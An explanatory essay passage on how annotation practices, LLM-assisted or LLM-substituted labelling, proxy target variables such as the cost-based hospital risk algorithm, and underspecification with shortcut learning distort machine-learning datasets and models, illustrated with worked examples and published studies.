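Voting among annotators has a good record. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues in which the merged judgments of non-experts matched expert quality on a range of language tasks. Voting works because careless mistakes seldom coincide. If each of five annotators independently errs 30% of the time, at least three of them err on the same item only 16% of the time.

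The result is different when most of the annotators lack the same piece of knowledge. Suppose five annotators judge a harmless post in African American English. Four are unfamiliar with the dialect, and each calls the post offensive with probability 0.7. One is familiar with it and does so with probability 0.1. The average annotator errs (4 × 0.7 + 0.1) / 5 = 58% of the time. The majority errs if at least three of the unfamiliar annotators call the post offensive, or if exactly two of them do and the familiar one joins in:

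- at least three of the four: 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ = 0.652
- exactly two of the four, plus the familiar annotator: 6 × 0.7² × 0.3² × 0.1 = 0.026

The total is 0.678, so the majority label is wrong about 68% of the time, ten percentage points more often than the average annotator. Hiring more people in the same proportions raises the majority's error rate, to about 82% with 20 unfamiliar annotators and five familiar ones. Replacing one unfamiliar annotator in the original five with a familiar one instead lowers the average error rate to 46% and the majority's to 43%.

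The annotators in this example vote independently, without seeing each other's answers. But they are all unfamiliar with the dialect, and that alone is enough for the vote to strengthen the error. A team that measures quality by how often annotators agree may even mistake the result for a sign of accurate labels.

### Annotators who see a model's answer first

Many teams now have a language model propose labels and ask people to check them. This seems safe because a person still approves every label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this practice with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* Most of the experiment used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination. Annotators could give each excerpt any number of 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or not wanting to catch the virus.

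Five people judged each excerpt in every version of the task. In the baseline version, they worked without help. In the others, they saw labels from the language model GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list that named AI as its source, or highlighted options. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

Without help, the annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. When they saw the proposals, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the presentation. Highlighting the options also raised the rate of unanimous agreement from 8% to 38%. The annotators felt more confident but worked no faster.

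The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the labels. Its average F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its plain list, although its answers were the same both times. Llama, another language model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it was graded against labels from annotators who had seen its own suggestions. Testing a model this way largely measures how much its suggestions influenced the annotators.

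The labels also gave a different picture of the community. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which people said they based their decisions on data, while annotators with GPT-4's list found 19.

The suggestions may have improved the labels. The task was subjective, unassisted annotators often disagreed, and GPT-4's suggestions may have included details they overlooked. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody knows the true labels. But even if the labels improved, the higher score would be poor evidence of GPT-4's ability, because its own suggestions had influenced the labels used to score it. Experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do, but the researchers didn't test this.

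In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with known answers, asking 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as the output of an AI system but had planted the errors themselves. Annotators caught 82% of the errors that were typos, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Among the 1,230 who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, those with a favorable view of it missed more errors. Half of the annotators had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and this half rejected fewer figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate annotators made no clear difference.

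So annotators' opinions can affect labels even when the question is purely factual. The opinion may be unrelated to the subject (here it was about AI, not emissions), which makes it easy to overlook.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset for inferring facts about speakers from what they say, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had recorded their own. This was a sensible safeguard because it kept the model from influencing their first labels but still let them use its labels to find things they had missed, such as that an Italian speaker who complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian was probably a vegetarian.

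### Annotators who hand the work to a model

A team can't control whether its annotators open an AI tool in another browser tab. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. They suspected that 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a website that caters to researchers, used AI, compared with 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, participants chose a scientist or technologist in 16 of the 46 suspected AI responses and in one of the other 153. The suspected AI answers to a question about drone data were also more similar to one another than the other answers were.

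Even with copy and paste disabled, at least 27.5% of participants on Mechanical Turk may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. The estimates of AI use are rough, because the samples were small and nobody could confirm who had used it. The task was also a survey, not labeling. But many older datasets got their labels from Mechanical Turk, and a team that used it the same way today might collect mostly one model's opinions.

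Answers copied from a language model are harder to detect in multiple-choice labels, because these have no writing style. Employers usually look for workers who disagree with their peers, but Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, explain that this check fails because workers who copy from the same model agree with one another. The researchers instead get a model's answers to the same questions and look for agreement between workers that those answers don't explain. For example, among posts that the model calls toxic, two workers who read the posts will give matching answers more often for the same post than for two different posts. For two workers who copy the model, there will be little or no difference.

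They tested this on real datasets in which they had replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. One dataset contained people's preferences between chatbot answers, the kind of judgment that developers use to train chatbots. The method ranked a random honest worker above a random cheater about 85% of the time, compared with 65% for a simple count of agreements and 50% for guessing. Real cheaters may be cleverer than the simulated ones, and the method would have difficulty detecting workers who form their own opinion and then blend it with the model's.

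Some researchers openly use a language model instead of crowdworkers. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects conclusions in social science. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 language models. They then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing positions on the economy than another's. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models they tried, and about half were wrong with small models. Most of the errors were failures to detect real differences. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% for classifying political ideology with some settings.

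Baumann and colleagues showed that a dishonest researcher could produce a "significant" result for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions. Better models made fewer errors, so the 31% figure is probably too high for the strongest models of late 2026, though even very accurate models sometimes led to wrong conclusions. As few as 100 human labels, without any model labels, kept false discoveries to around 10%, but a sample that small can easily miss a real effect.

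A model that labels a whole dataset is in effect its only annotator. Asking the model five times is no substitute for asking five people, because if it misinterprets a dialect, most of its answers would probably contain the same error.

### Should the disagreement be kept?

Many researchers think a split vote among labelers is often information worth keeping. Traditionalists who dislike a post full of swearwords and people who shrug it off may both understand it perfectly well. Neither group has then made a mistake, and a single label hides their disagreement. Sap and colleagues (2021) argue that a majority vote is inadequate for judgments of toxicity, and suggest that models could predict how ratings vary between people or groups.

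One objection is that a platform must either remove a post or leave it up, so it needs a single answer. Another is that some disagreement is error. In the invented vote, the four unfamiliar annotators misread a harmless post, and recording it as "58% offensive" would preserve their misunderstanding. The anti-Black posts raise a harder problem. People with racist beliefs presumably understood those posts and didn't mind them, and few would want a moderation system to give that view proportional weight. Sap and colleagues want to shift power toward the people whom abuse targets, which is hard to reconcile with counting every annotator equally.

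The case for keeping disagreement in the *dataset* still seems strong. If a dataset includes each person's answer, its users can compute the majority themselves, but they can't recover the individual answers if it records only the majority.

To preserve disagreement between annotators, the team has to store each person's answers separately, along with any background that matters for the task, such as familiarity with a dialect. It also needs another way to catch careless work, since it can no longer treat disagreement as a sign of low quality. Rahman and colleagues designed their task so they could check whether each annotator's own answers were consistent.

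It also needs many more annotators. Suppose a team wants to estimate, to within ten percentage points, what share of familiar readers would find a particular post offensive. If the true share is 10%, the team needs about 35 of these readers for the usual 95% margin of error. Rahman and colleagues paid roughly 50 cents per tweet for three judgments, so 35 would cost about $6 per tweet, and probably more if the readers are hard to find. A cheaper option is to collect a few judgments on each of many posts and have a model estimate the pattern for each group.

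Finally, somebody has to decide whose judgment counts for a given use. For the example post, a good model would predict that 70% of unfamiliar readers and 10% of familiar ones would call it offensive, and the platform's staff would have to choose which figure to act on. If the label is just the majority vote, whoever recruited the annotators has already made that choice, possibly without noticing.

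## What happens when the system is asked to predict the wrong thing?

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. A hospital's billing records may be correct to the cent, with no annotator's opinion in them, but they show only what a patient's care cost. A model trained on them will predict that cost, not how much care the patient needed.

Most projects start from an aim that no dataset records, such as hiring good salespeople or finding patients who need help. Data scientists use the term "problem formulation" for turning such an aim into a target variable. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. Nobody keeps records of how personable people are, so the employer predicts sales figures instead. Similarly, a hospital that wants to find patients who need help might look for patients who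 will be seriously ill next year, then for patients whose care will be expensive, and end up predicting next year's cost. Each step is sensible enough, since sick people do cost more on average.

Even people with some training find it hard to choose what a system should predict. For *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023), 37 students who had taken a machine-learning class described a prediction task in a field of their choice. In the team that chose organ transplants, some members wanted to decide who *should* receive an organ, while others wanted to predict who *would* receive one. Records of past transplants show only who received an organ.

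### Need and cost

Suppose a hospital offers extra nursing help to patients whose predicted cost for next year is at least $4,000. Treating a chronic condition properly takes $1,000 of care a year. Patients who live near the hospital get all of that care, but patients who live far away miss appointments and get only $700 worth per condition. Let Y* be the cost of the care a patient needs, which the hospital wants to know, and let Y be the cost of the care the patient gets, which the hospital records.

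| Chronic conditions | Care needed (Y*) | Recorded cost (Y), nearby patient | Recorded cost (Y), distant patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,800 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| 6 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $4,200 |

Patients who live near the hospital qualify for extra help with four conditions, but distant patients need six. A distant patient with five conditions therefore gets no extra help, despite being sicker than some nearby patients who do.

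The table assumes that the model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, so prediction errors can't be the cause. Write D for the gap Y* − Y, and R for a patient's score. The difference in need between distant and nearby patients with the same score is then

E[Y* | R, far] − E[Y* | R, near] = (E[Y | R, far] − E[Y | R, near]) + (E[D | R, far] − E[D | R, near])

where E[Y* | R, far] is the average need among distant patients with score R, and the other terms work the same way. The first bracket on the right is the difference in recorded cost. A better cost model can bring it down to zero. The other bracket is the difference in unmet need, and improving the cost predictions does nothing to close it. At a score of $7,000, for instance, nearby patients have seven conditions and distant patients have ten. Their recorded costs are equal, but the distant patients need $3,000 more care.

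The harm comes from the difference between the groups. If everybody got $700 worth of care per condition, the hospital could lower its cutoff to $2,800 and pick exactly the right patients.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, proved a version of this for linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of the inputs. They measured error by the average squared difference between the prediction and the true outcome:

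error when trained on Y ≥ error when trained on Y* + penalty

Both errors are errors in predicting Y*. The penalty is zero if the gap is unrelated to the inputs and to Y*. Otherwise, the penalty can remain no matter how many patient records the hospital collects.

Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem either, and the hospital's model would get a perfect score. Passi and Barocas point out that test data are usually labeled the same way as training data, so the test measures how well the model predicts the label.

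### Better predictions, worse decisions

A more accurate cost model can do more harm. Suppose half of the patients live far away and the model uses only the number of conditions each patient has. It predicts the average cost, $850 per condition, so every patient needs five conditions to qualify. The prediction is wrong for every patient, but equally sick people are treated equally. If the hospital then adds patients' addresses, the errors in predicted cost disappear, but one group again qualifies with four conditions while the other needs six.

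Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that under fairly general conditions a developer should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Their main example uses arrests as a proxy for crime, but the same reasoning applies to hospitals. Suppose two patients had the same bills last year, but one lives much farther from the hospital. Because a long journey discourages visits, the distant patient was probably sicker to run up the same bill, and will probably have greater needs next year. But the journey will also hold down next year's bill. Living far away is then correlated with higher need but lower cost, so a model that uses the address to predict cost will get need wrong.

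If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more inputs generally help, as most developers expect. But developers can seldom tell from the data whether the difference is only noise, because nobody has recorded the true outcome.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which biased labels led to more unequal results when the other inputs strongly revealed a person's group. Removing such inputs could reduce the harm. In two datasets whose inputs revealed little about the group, even the highest level of label bias made no significant difference.

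### Equal scores, unequal health

The best-known real case closely resembles the invented one. Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programs are expensive, so an algorithm helps choose the patients. By industry estimates, these commercial tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

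Outsiders can rarely see what a commercial algorithm predicts or what data it uses, but a large academic hospital gave the researchers the scores, the inputs and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients for 2013 to 2015. All of the patients had insurance. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, along with facts such as age and sex. It didn't use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

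The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Lab results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with equal scores. The difference in blood sugar control alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality, according to earlier research that the paper cites.

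The algorithm was built to predict costs, and when the researchers compared those instead, the bias nearly disappeared. Black patients with the median score cost $5,147 in the following year, and white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Cost is misleading here because Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had less spending on surgery and specialists, but more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, distrust of the medical system, prejudice among doctors, and jobs and child care that leave no time for appointments. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more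 of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

None of this is visible in the averages. Black patients cost more than white patients overall ($8,442 against $7,540 a year) because they were sicker, and their average score was slightly higher. Someone who checked only whether the algorithm gave Black patients low scores would have found nothing wrong.

To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital made this change, though people sometimes quote the result as the effect of a repair. The simulation also relied on patients' actual health, which no model can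 predict perfectly, and it counted mild and grave conditions equally.

### The same patients with other targets

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models, each to predict a different target. They trained all three in the same way, without race as an input, and tested them on patients held back from training. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

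| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, though all three had some ability to predict the others. But the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high under the conditions model as under the cost model. A developer who compared the three on general predictive quality could have justified any of them, and might easily have chosen the cost model because the billing data were tidy.

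The 26.7% figure is a better guide than the 46.5% to what changing the target can achieve, because it comes from a model's predictions. It is still a large improvement, and it required no new algorithm.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the model, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and the improved version was still only planned when the paper came out.

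The paper doesn't name the product, but Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group. On October 25, 2019, the day the study came out, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the company's chief executive. They told the company to either show that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it.

According to Healthcare Finance News, UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that the model was "highly predictive of cost". In a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum also called their conclusion "misleading", saying that the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide how patients were selected, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise.

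Optum was right that doctors had a say in who joined the program, and the study examined their choices. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%. The doctors may have had good reasons that the simulation left out, but there is little sign that their expertise made up for the score's flaws.

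### How teams choose a target

Cost was the industry's usual choice, and few people see how such choices are made. Passi and Barocas report on six months of fieldwork in 2017 at a large American internet company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. One of the company's businesses sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads.

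The staff disagreed about what made a lead high quality, but they settled on whether a dealer would be willing to finance the person. Dealers differed in whom they would finance, so the plan was to match each person with the dealer most likely to say yes. However, few dealers reported their decisions, so there wasn't enough data to learn from. The business had rough credit scores for about 10% of its leads, and the team tried to predict the rest. The scores came as overlapping ranges because suppliers divided them differently. Then the analysts pointed out that people with a score above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the target became whether a person's score was above 500.

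Even then, the best model was barely more accurate than a coin flip. Many of the leads fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cutoff. Free tax data didn't help, and the team didn't want to pay for better data without knowing whether it would. The project stopped two months later. By then, one analyst blamed the failure on how hard it was to tell one kind of bad credit from another, which nobody had set out to do.

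The changes of target would have affected borrowers differently. Matching people to dealers would have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The 500 cutoff would have excluded everyone below it, even people like those whom dealers had financed before. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which is worse. The staff didn't discuss that question, and changed the target because of the data they had and what other data would cost.

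A single project might be unusual, but later interviews describe similar pressures. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. ("Bricolage" means making do with whatever is at hand.) The interviewees judged a possible target by five criteria:

- **Validity:** whether it measures what they care about.
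- **Predictive performance:** how accurately a model can predict it.
- **Simplicity:** how easily they can explain and maintain it.
- **Resource requirements:** how much money and effort it takes.
- **Portability:** whether it will work in other schools or clinics.

When a prediction target fell short, the modelers interviewed often swapped it for another. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with heart disease, but switched to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. Kidney function was closely related to some of the measurements the model used as inputs, so the better predictions may not have meant much. The modeler accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, not to treat patients.

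Others combined several measures. One interviewee wanted to predict the work ethic of new college students and defined it as the gap between their school grades and the grades predicted from their test scores. Students who scored low on this measure later turned out to be more willing to copy homework, which is some evidence that it measured something real. Another interviewee combined several signs of student engagement, then abandoned the combined measure because colleagues distrusted it whenever it showed that their new product features hadn't worked.

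Interviewees were flexible about validity but often strict about accuracy. One let a project go ahead only if the model ranked a case with the outcome above a case without it at least 70% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues note that accuracy is a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. As a result, teams probably drift toward whatever is easy to predict. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks and described their own past work, so the study can't show how common any of this is. If anything, they were probably more careful than average.

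### Was cost the right target for a payer?

One defense of the hospital algorithm is that it predicted what its buyers wanted to know. Care programs are partly meant to save money, and insurers have good reason to focus on expensive patients. A professional comparison of ten widely used risk algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. An earlier conference abstract on the same research, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), accepts much of this defense. It says that cost "is being appropriately optimized" from the private point of view, and traces the bias to the difference between what health companies want and what society wants. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) builds the same distinction into its theory of regulation, giving the algorithm's designer one objective and the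 policymaker another.

This defense works for some uses. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs to know what patients will cost, and correcting the forecast for unmet need would make it wrong.

Total cost is a weaker target for choosing patients, because the algorithm's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs. Even if saving money had been the only goal, total cost would have been a doubtful target, because a program saves nothing on an expensive treatment that the patient will need anyway. Obermeyer and colleagues report that care programs don't reduce costs overall. They work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A payer who wants savings should therefore predict avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs captured 21.5% of those costs in its top group, compared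 with 18.7% for the total-cost model, and its top group included about 50% more Black patients.

A program needs a prediction of how much each patient would benefit, which is different from both cost and illness. Some very sick people gain little from an extra nurse. The hospitals assumed that those with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the researchers' alternative targets depend on much the same assumption.

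### When there may be no good proxy

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases "are fixable". A later review, *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024), says more cautiously that this is true "at least in some circumstances". The hospital case was favorable because the health records already contained a better target.

Even that target can miss illnesses, because a condition counts only if a doctor has recorded it. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9, so some of their illnesses probably went unrecorded. If so, the real difference in health at equal scores was larger than the study found, and a model trained on recorded conditions would still underestimate Black patients' needs.

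In other cases, correcting the target introduces a different problem. Some models for lung cancer screening predict who will get the disease. Another predicts how many years of life a scan would save, which seems closer to the purpose of screening. But Black Americans have shorter lives on average, for reasons that include income and where they live, so Coots and colleagues report a concern that this model may undervalue screening them. Models of heart risk have improved by predicting more conditions. An early one predicted only coronary heart disease and left out heart failure, which is more common among Black people. The American Heart Association's newer equations include both.

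Mikhaeil and colleagues propose keeping the flawed proxy and modeling the gap. If the invented hospital knew that distant patients get $700 worth of care per condition, it could divide their predicted cost by 700 to estimate how many conditions they have. The patient with a predicted cost of $3,500 would correctly count as having five conditions and get help. However, the $700 figure has to come from outside the billing data, and an error in it can change who gets help. If the hospital believed the figure was $900, the same patient would count as having 3.9 conditions and still miss out. If it believed $500, distant patients would qualify with only three conditions. Where nobody knows the figure, Mikhaeil and colleagues suggest trying a range of values to see how much the predictions depend on it. They also acknowledge that the correction may be illegal if it uses membership of a protected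 group, such as race.

Measuring the true outcome for a small sample is often the better option. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees wanted to know whether changes to an online learning platform helped weak readers, but had proper reading scores from only a few schools. The interviewee used performance in an early lesson as a proxy and checked it against the available scores. A hospital could also give a few hundred patients a full examination, wherever they live, and compare the results with their risk scores. This would cost far less than examining everyone and would show whether the gap between the results and the risk scores differs between groups.

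Sometimes no such check is possible, or the check shows that the target is bad and nothing better exists. One interviewee built a model to flag clinic patients at risk of celiac disease, and it predicted test results well. But only patients who already looked ill had been tested, while the model was meant for everyone who came in. The team couldn't find a way around this and dropped the project. Nobody else in the study reported dropping a project, though several doubted their targets.

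## What happens when many different models answer the question equally well?

Even with sound labels and a suitable target, the data may not determine which model is best. The bank in the opening example had four rules that fitted its records perfectly but disagreed about two kinds of applicant. Large modern models often have more adjustable numbers than training examples, so many settings can fit equally well. A team normally trains one model, checks its score and puts it to use without seeing the alternatives.

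### Two identical columns

Suppose the bank's file has one column for whether a borrower has a job and another for whether a salary arrives in the borrower's account, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every past borrower with a job received a salary by bank transfer, so the two columns are identical. To keep things simple, suppose also that everyone with a job repaid and everyone without one defaulted. The model predicts repayment (1) or default (0) from a weighted sum:

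f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

For a borrower with a job, both inputs are 1 and the prediction is w₁ + w₂, which is correct whenever the weights add up to 1. For a borrower without a job, the prediction is 0 whatever the weights are. Then someone with a job who gets paid in cash applies, so the inputs are 1 and 0.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Average loss on past borrowers | Prediction for the new applicant |
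|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

More records of the same kind wouldn't help the bank choose between these models. Testing them on held-back borrowers wouldn't help either, because the columns match for those borrowers too.

The bank's final weights depend on where training starts. Training usually begins with random weights and adjusts each one in small steps that reduce the loss. Because the columns are identical, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. If training starts at (0.6, −0.2), it ends at (0.9, 0.1), and the model gives the new applicant 0.9. If it starts at (−0.2, 0.6), the same applicant gets 0.1. The starting weights come from a random-number generator, so the applicant's loan can depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that a programmer uses to start the generator.

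In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification. A pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a model. It is underspecified if it could return many models with nearly the same error on new cases from the same source as the training data. This does harm when those models behave differently on other cases, because the pipeline selects one for reasons unrelated to the goal. A preference built into the algorithm can make the choice predictable, but not necessarily right. For example, an algorithm that always starts at (0, 0) will always give the cash-paid applicant 0.5.

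Columns in real data are rarely identical, but in genetics they often come close. D'Amour and colleagues found 4,054 genetic variants associated with pressure inside the eye and sorted them into 129 clusters of closely correlated variants. Researchers usually keep one variant from each cluster. The team built 1,000 models that kept different ones and trained them on data from 82,309 British people. The models did about equally well on 9,662 other British people, but their results varied far more on 14,898 people with other genetic backgrounds. A model's rank in the British test barely predicted its rank in the second test (the correlation was 0.135). Models using the variants that standard software recommends did slightly better than models using random picks in the British test, and no better in the second.

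### Surgical ink

Underspecification is easy to confuse with shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that predicts the label in the training data but has no causal connection to the task. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists typical sources of shortcuts in medicine, such as marks left by a particular scanner and the routines of a particular hospital.

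The best-known case involves the violet ink doctors use to mark suspicious spots on the skin. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink. Without ink, the network cleared 90 of the harmless moles. With ink, it cleared only 49. When the researchers cropped the photographs to remove the ink, it cleared 104, perhaps because cropping also removed other distractions. The researchers suggest that ink was common on the melanomas in the training photographs.

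D'Amour and colleagues point out that a doctor may mark a lesion because of something the photograph doesn't show. If so, the ink carries information, and a model that uses it will score higher on an ordinary test than one that ignores it. Every top-scoring model will then rely on the ink, and training with a new random seed won't remove this defect. In the bank example, by contrast, a model scores equally well whichever of the two columns it uses.

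Retraining with several seeds can therefore help tell the two problems apart. If all the models fail in the same way, the data probably reward the shortcut, and fixing it may require different photographs or accepting a lower test score. If only some fail, the data do not determine whether a model uses the shortcut, and a better model may be available with the same score.

Later experiments confirm that models follow such rewards. *ICON decomposition* (2026) added artificial marks to some images in a skin-cancer collection, and how much the models relied on the marks depended on how the marks were planted. A melanoma detector in *From What to How* (2025) had learned to treat redness as a sign that a lesion was *not* melanoma. When the researchers manipulated the red in the test images, the detector's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions.

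A shortcut can also affect one group more than another. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested OpenFlamingo, an openly available model that takes images and text. Adding purple dots to pictures of skin made the model more likely to call them malignant. When the researchers put worked examples in the prompt, the dots no longer affected the model's answers for light skin but still did for dark skin. They suspect that the examples contained different amounts of ink for different skin types.

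### Retraining the same model

A stress test evaluates a model on inputs chosen to check one expectation about it. The bank, for example, might check that applicants with jobs get credit however their employers pay them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidate models. A single applicant paid in cash is enough to decide between the bank's models.

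D'Amour and colleagues ran such tests on several kinds of pipeline. They kept the data and training procedure fixed and retrained with different random seeds. In the health-records experiment, they also varied the type of network. After checking that the ordinary test scores were close, they compared the models on separate groups of people, on data from new conditions, or on pairs of inputs that differed in one detail.

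Fifty image-recognition models averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, their average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread shows that the training data hadn't determined how a model would handle the pixelated images. The lower average doesn't show this, since the harder images alone could have caused it.

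The researchers also retrained a detector of diabetic eye disease ten times. The ten models varied more on 287 photographs taken with a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 ordinary test images. The smaller sample is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models estimated risk almost identically for the four familiar types of camera but quite differently for the new one.

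The result for skin type is weaker. Ten versions of a model that identifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy on some skin types than overall. Each p-value in the table is the probability that chance alone would produce at least as much variation. Type I is the palest skin.

| Skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

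Only type IV stands out, and with four comparisons there is about an 11% chance that at least one p-value would be that low by luck. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

The evidence on gender is much stronger. Developers first train BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on general text and then fine-tune it, or train it further, for a particular task. The researchers did the general training five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. For many jobs, the researchers checked whether a model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They then compared the answers with the share of women in each job.

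The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, though all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. On another task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across models of different types, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model. More accurate models didn't have noticeably stronger gender associations.

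D'Amour and colleagues found both problems when they trained 20 sets of word embeddings on the same news and Wikipedia text. Associations with gender were strong in all 20, so they probably came from the text. Associations with race varied so much that their statistical significance often depended on the random seed used in training.

The last pipeline predicted acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Hospitals do most routine blood tests in the morning, and a test at another hour can mean the staff are worried. To see whether the models relied on such habits, the researchers changed the recorded times and deleted blood tests that weren't directly relevant. When they moved early-morning readings to the afternoon, one model dropped 1,400 of its warnings, and another, which differed only in its random seed, dropped 1,206. The two models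 had only 423 dropped warnings in common. The data had about 333,000 such readings, so most predictions didn't change, but each dropped warning could mean a missed kidney injury.

### Newer models

These experiments date from 2020, but later ones have found the same thing. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 medical-imaging models in sets of 50 for *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). The models in a set differed only in the starting weights of their last layer. At least one of the 50 models disagreed with the others on 1.2% of the images in the most consistent set, which classified blood cells, and on 50% in the least consistent, which looked for tumors in breast ultrasound scans.

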